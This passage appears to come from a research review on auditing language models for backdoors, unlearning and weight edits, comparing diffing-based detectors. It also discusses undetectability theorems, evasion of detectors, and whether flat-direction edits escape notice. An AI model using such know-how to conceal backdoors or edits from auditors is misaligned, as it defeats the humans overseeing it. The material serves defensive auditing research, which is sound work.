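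Despite these results, the direction of an edit may still be readable in large models. Lelle's statistic uses only lengths, and Zhong and Raghunathan could interpret directions in commercial models with seven or eight billion weights. But the J++-lens comparison stopped at four billion weights, so the strongest weight-based method remains untested on larger models.

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on prompts with assorted opening phrases, and it worked on the larger Qwen model without adjustment. It benefits when phrases other than the exact trigger also activate the backdoor. An adapter trained with one citation of an internet standard (an RFC) as its trigger also approved 96% of malicious prompts that cited other RFCs, but only 17% of those that cited other kinds of standard. The detector's AUC was still about 0.92 when none of the test phrases resembled the trigger. But when a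 different trigger made of common words was used, no other category of phrase activated the backdoor, and one of the detector's two statistics failed completely.

### Detecting unlearning from outputs

Unlearning should be easier than a backdoor to notice from answers alone, because it is meant to change the model's behaviour on a recognisable subject. An auditor can ask about dangerous biology or a famous novel without knowing a secret phrase. Some methods also leave obvious damage. Zhong and Raghunathan saw the RMU and circuit-breaking models produce nonsense when asked about the removed material.

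Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found persistent traces of unlearning in what models write and in their internal representations. They detect these traces by training a classifier on labelled examples. This method suits an auditor who knows which unlearning methods are in use and can collect answers from models with and without them. It would be harder to apply to an unfamiliar unlearning method.

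Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, address the narrower question of what a model has unlearned. They point out that someone may be able to infer this even when the knowledge itself can no longer be retrieved. Such an inference would reveal what the developer wanted to hide.

*ForgetMark* (2026) uses the trace left by unlearning to prove who owns a model. The owner makes the model unlearn a small set of chosen answers and later checks whether their probabilities are unusually low. This is evidence that unlearning can be measured by someone who knows which questions to ask, but not that a stranger would find it.

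### What comparison cannot guarantee

Someone who anticipates a particular detector can evade it, and this applies to every method tested here.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that some backdoors cannot be reliably detected even by an auditor who has all the weights and unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, followed by layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Earlier proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues covered networks with one hidden layer and auditors with limited computing power.

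None of these proofs relies on low curvature. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that honest and dishonest training could produce nearly the same range of weights, and their proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss around the finished weights. The auditor in this setting also has no earlier copy of the model to subtract, because the backdoor is there from the start.

The theorems may therefore have little relevance to someone who fine-tunes a public model on poisoned data. Khilar cites a 2026 argument by Kaneko that such training can install only backdoors simple enough to learn, and that an auditor who has the weights can reconstruct those backdoors.

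### The missing test on flat edits

No published study appears to have tried model diffing on edits deliberately confined to flat directions. CrispEdit, by Ikram and colleagues, produces the obvious edits to test because it limits the change in outputs on retained text. The nearest evidence comes from the backdoors trained to leave no trace, which stayed visible in the weights. But that training suppressed particular words and did not confine the weight changes to flat directions.

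There are theoretical reasons to expect that edits in flat directions are easier to find, and others to expect that they are harder. Confining an edit to fewer directions can lengthen the shortest weight change that produces a given effect, but never shorten it. If the permitted directions contain a quarter of the squared norm of the edit loss's gradient, the shortest edit with the same first-order effect is twice as long as it would be without the restriction. A longer weight difference should be easier to notice.

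The edit may not be easier to interpret, though. If a direction uvᵀ is flat because the input pattern v is rare, u can be an ordinary direction that a lens translates well into tokens. If it is flat because u has little influence on the loss, u has little effect on what the later layers compute on ordinary text. The lens estimates those layers' effect largely from such text, so its list of tokens for u could be mostly noise. Comparing CrispEdit with AlphaEdit, which permits only flatness due to rare inputs, would help distinguish the two cases.

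An experiment to settle the question could have five steps:

1. Give copies of one model the same edit without restrictions, with AlphaEdit, and with CrispEdit at several thresholds. Train each copy until the edit works equally well.
2. Make a control for each copy, using the same prompts and the same restriction but normal answers.
3. Record the length of each weight difference, its curvature for the retain loss, and the KL divergence on the auditor's text.
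4. Run weight, activation and output diffing, and give the resulting word lists to readers who do not know what the edit was.
5. Repeat the test with the edit mixed into a much larger harmless fine-tune.

The edits should include a backdoor, an unlearned subject and some changed facts. Each group would need about 30 independently edited models to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 60% one. CrispEdit takes only minutes to run, so making that many models looks feasible.

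Suppose readers miss flat edits in the outputs but identify them from the weights as often as unrestricted edits. Then flatness hides an edit only from auditors who don't have the original model. But if readers also identify edits from the weights less often as the directions get flatter, even among edits of equal length, flatness hides what an edit does from an auditor who has both models.
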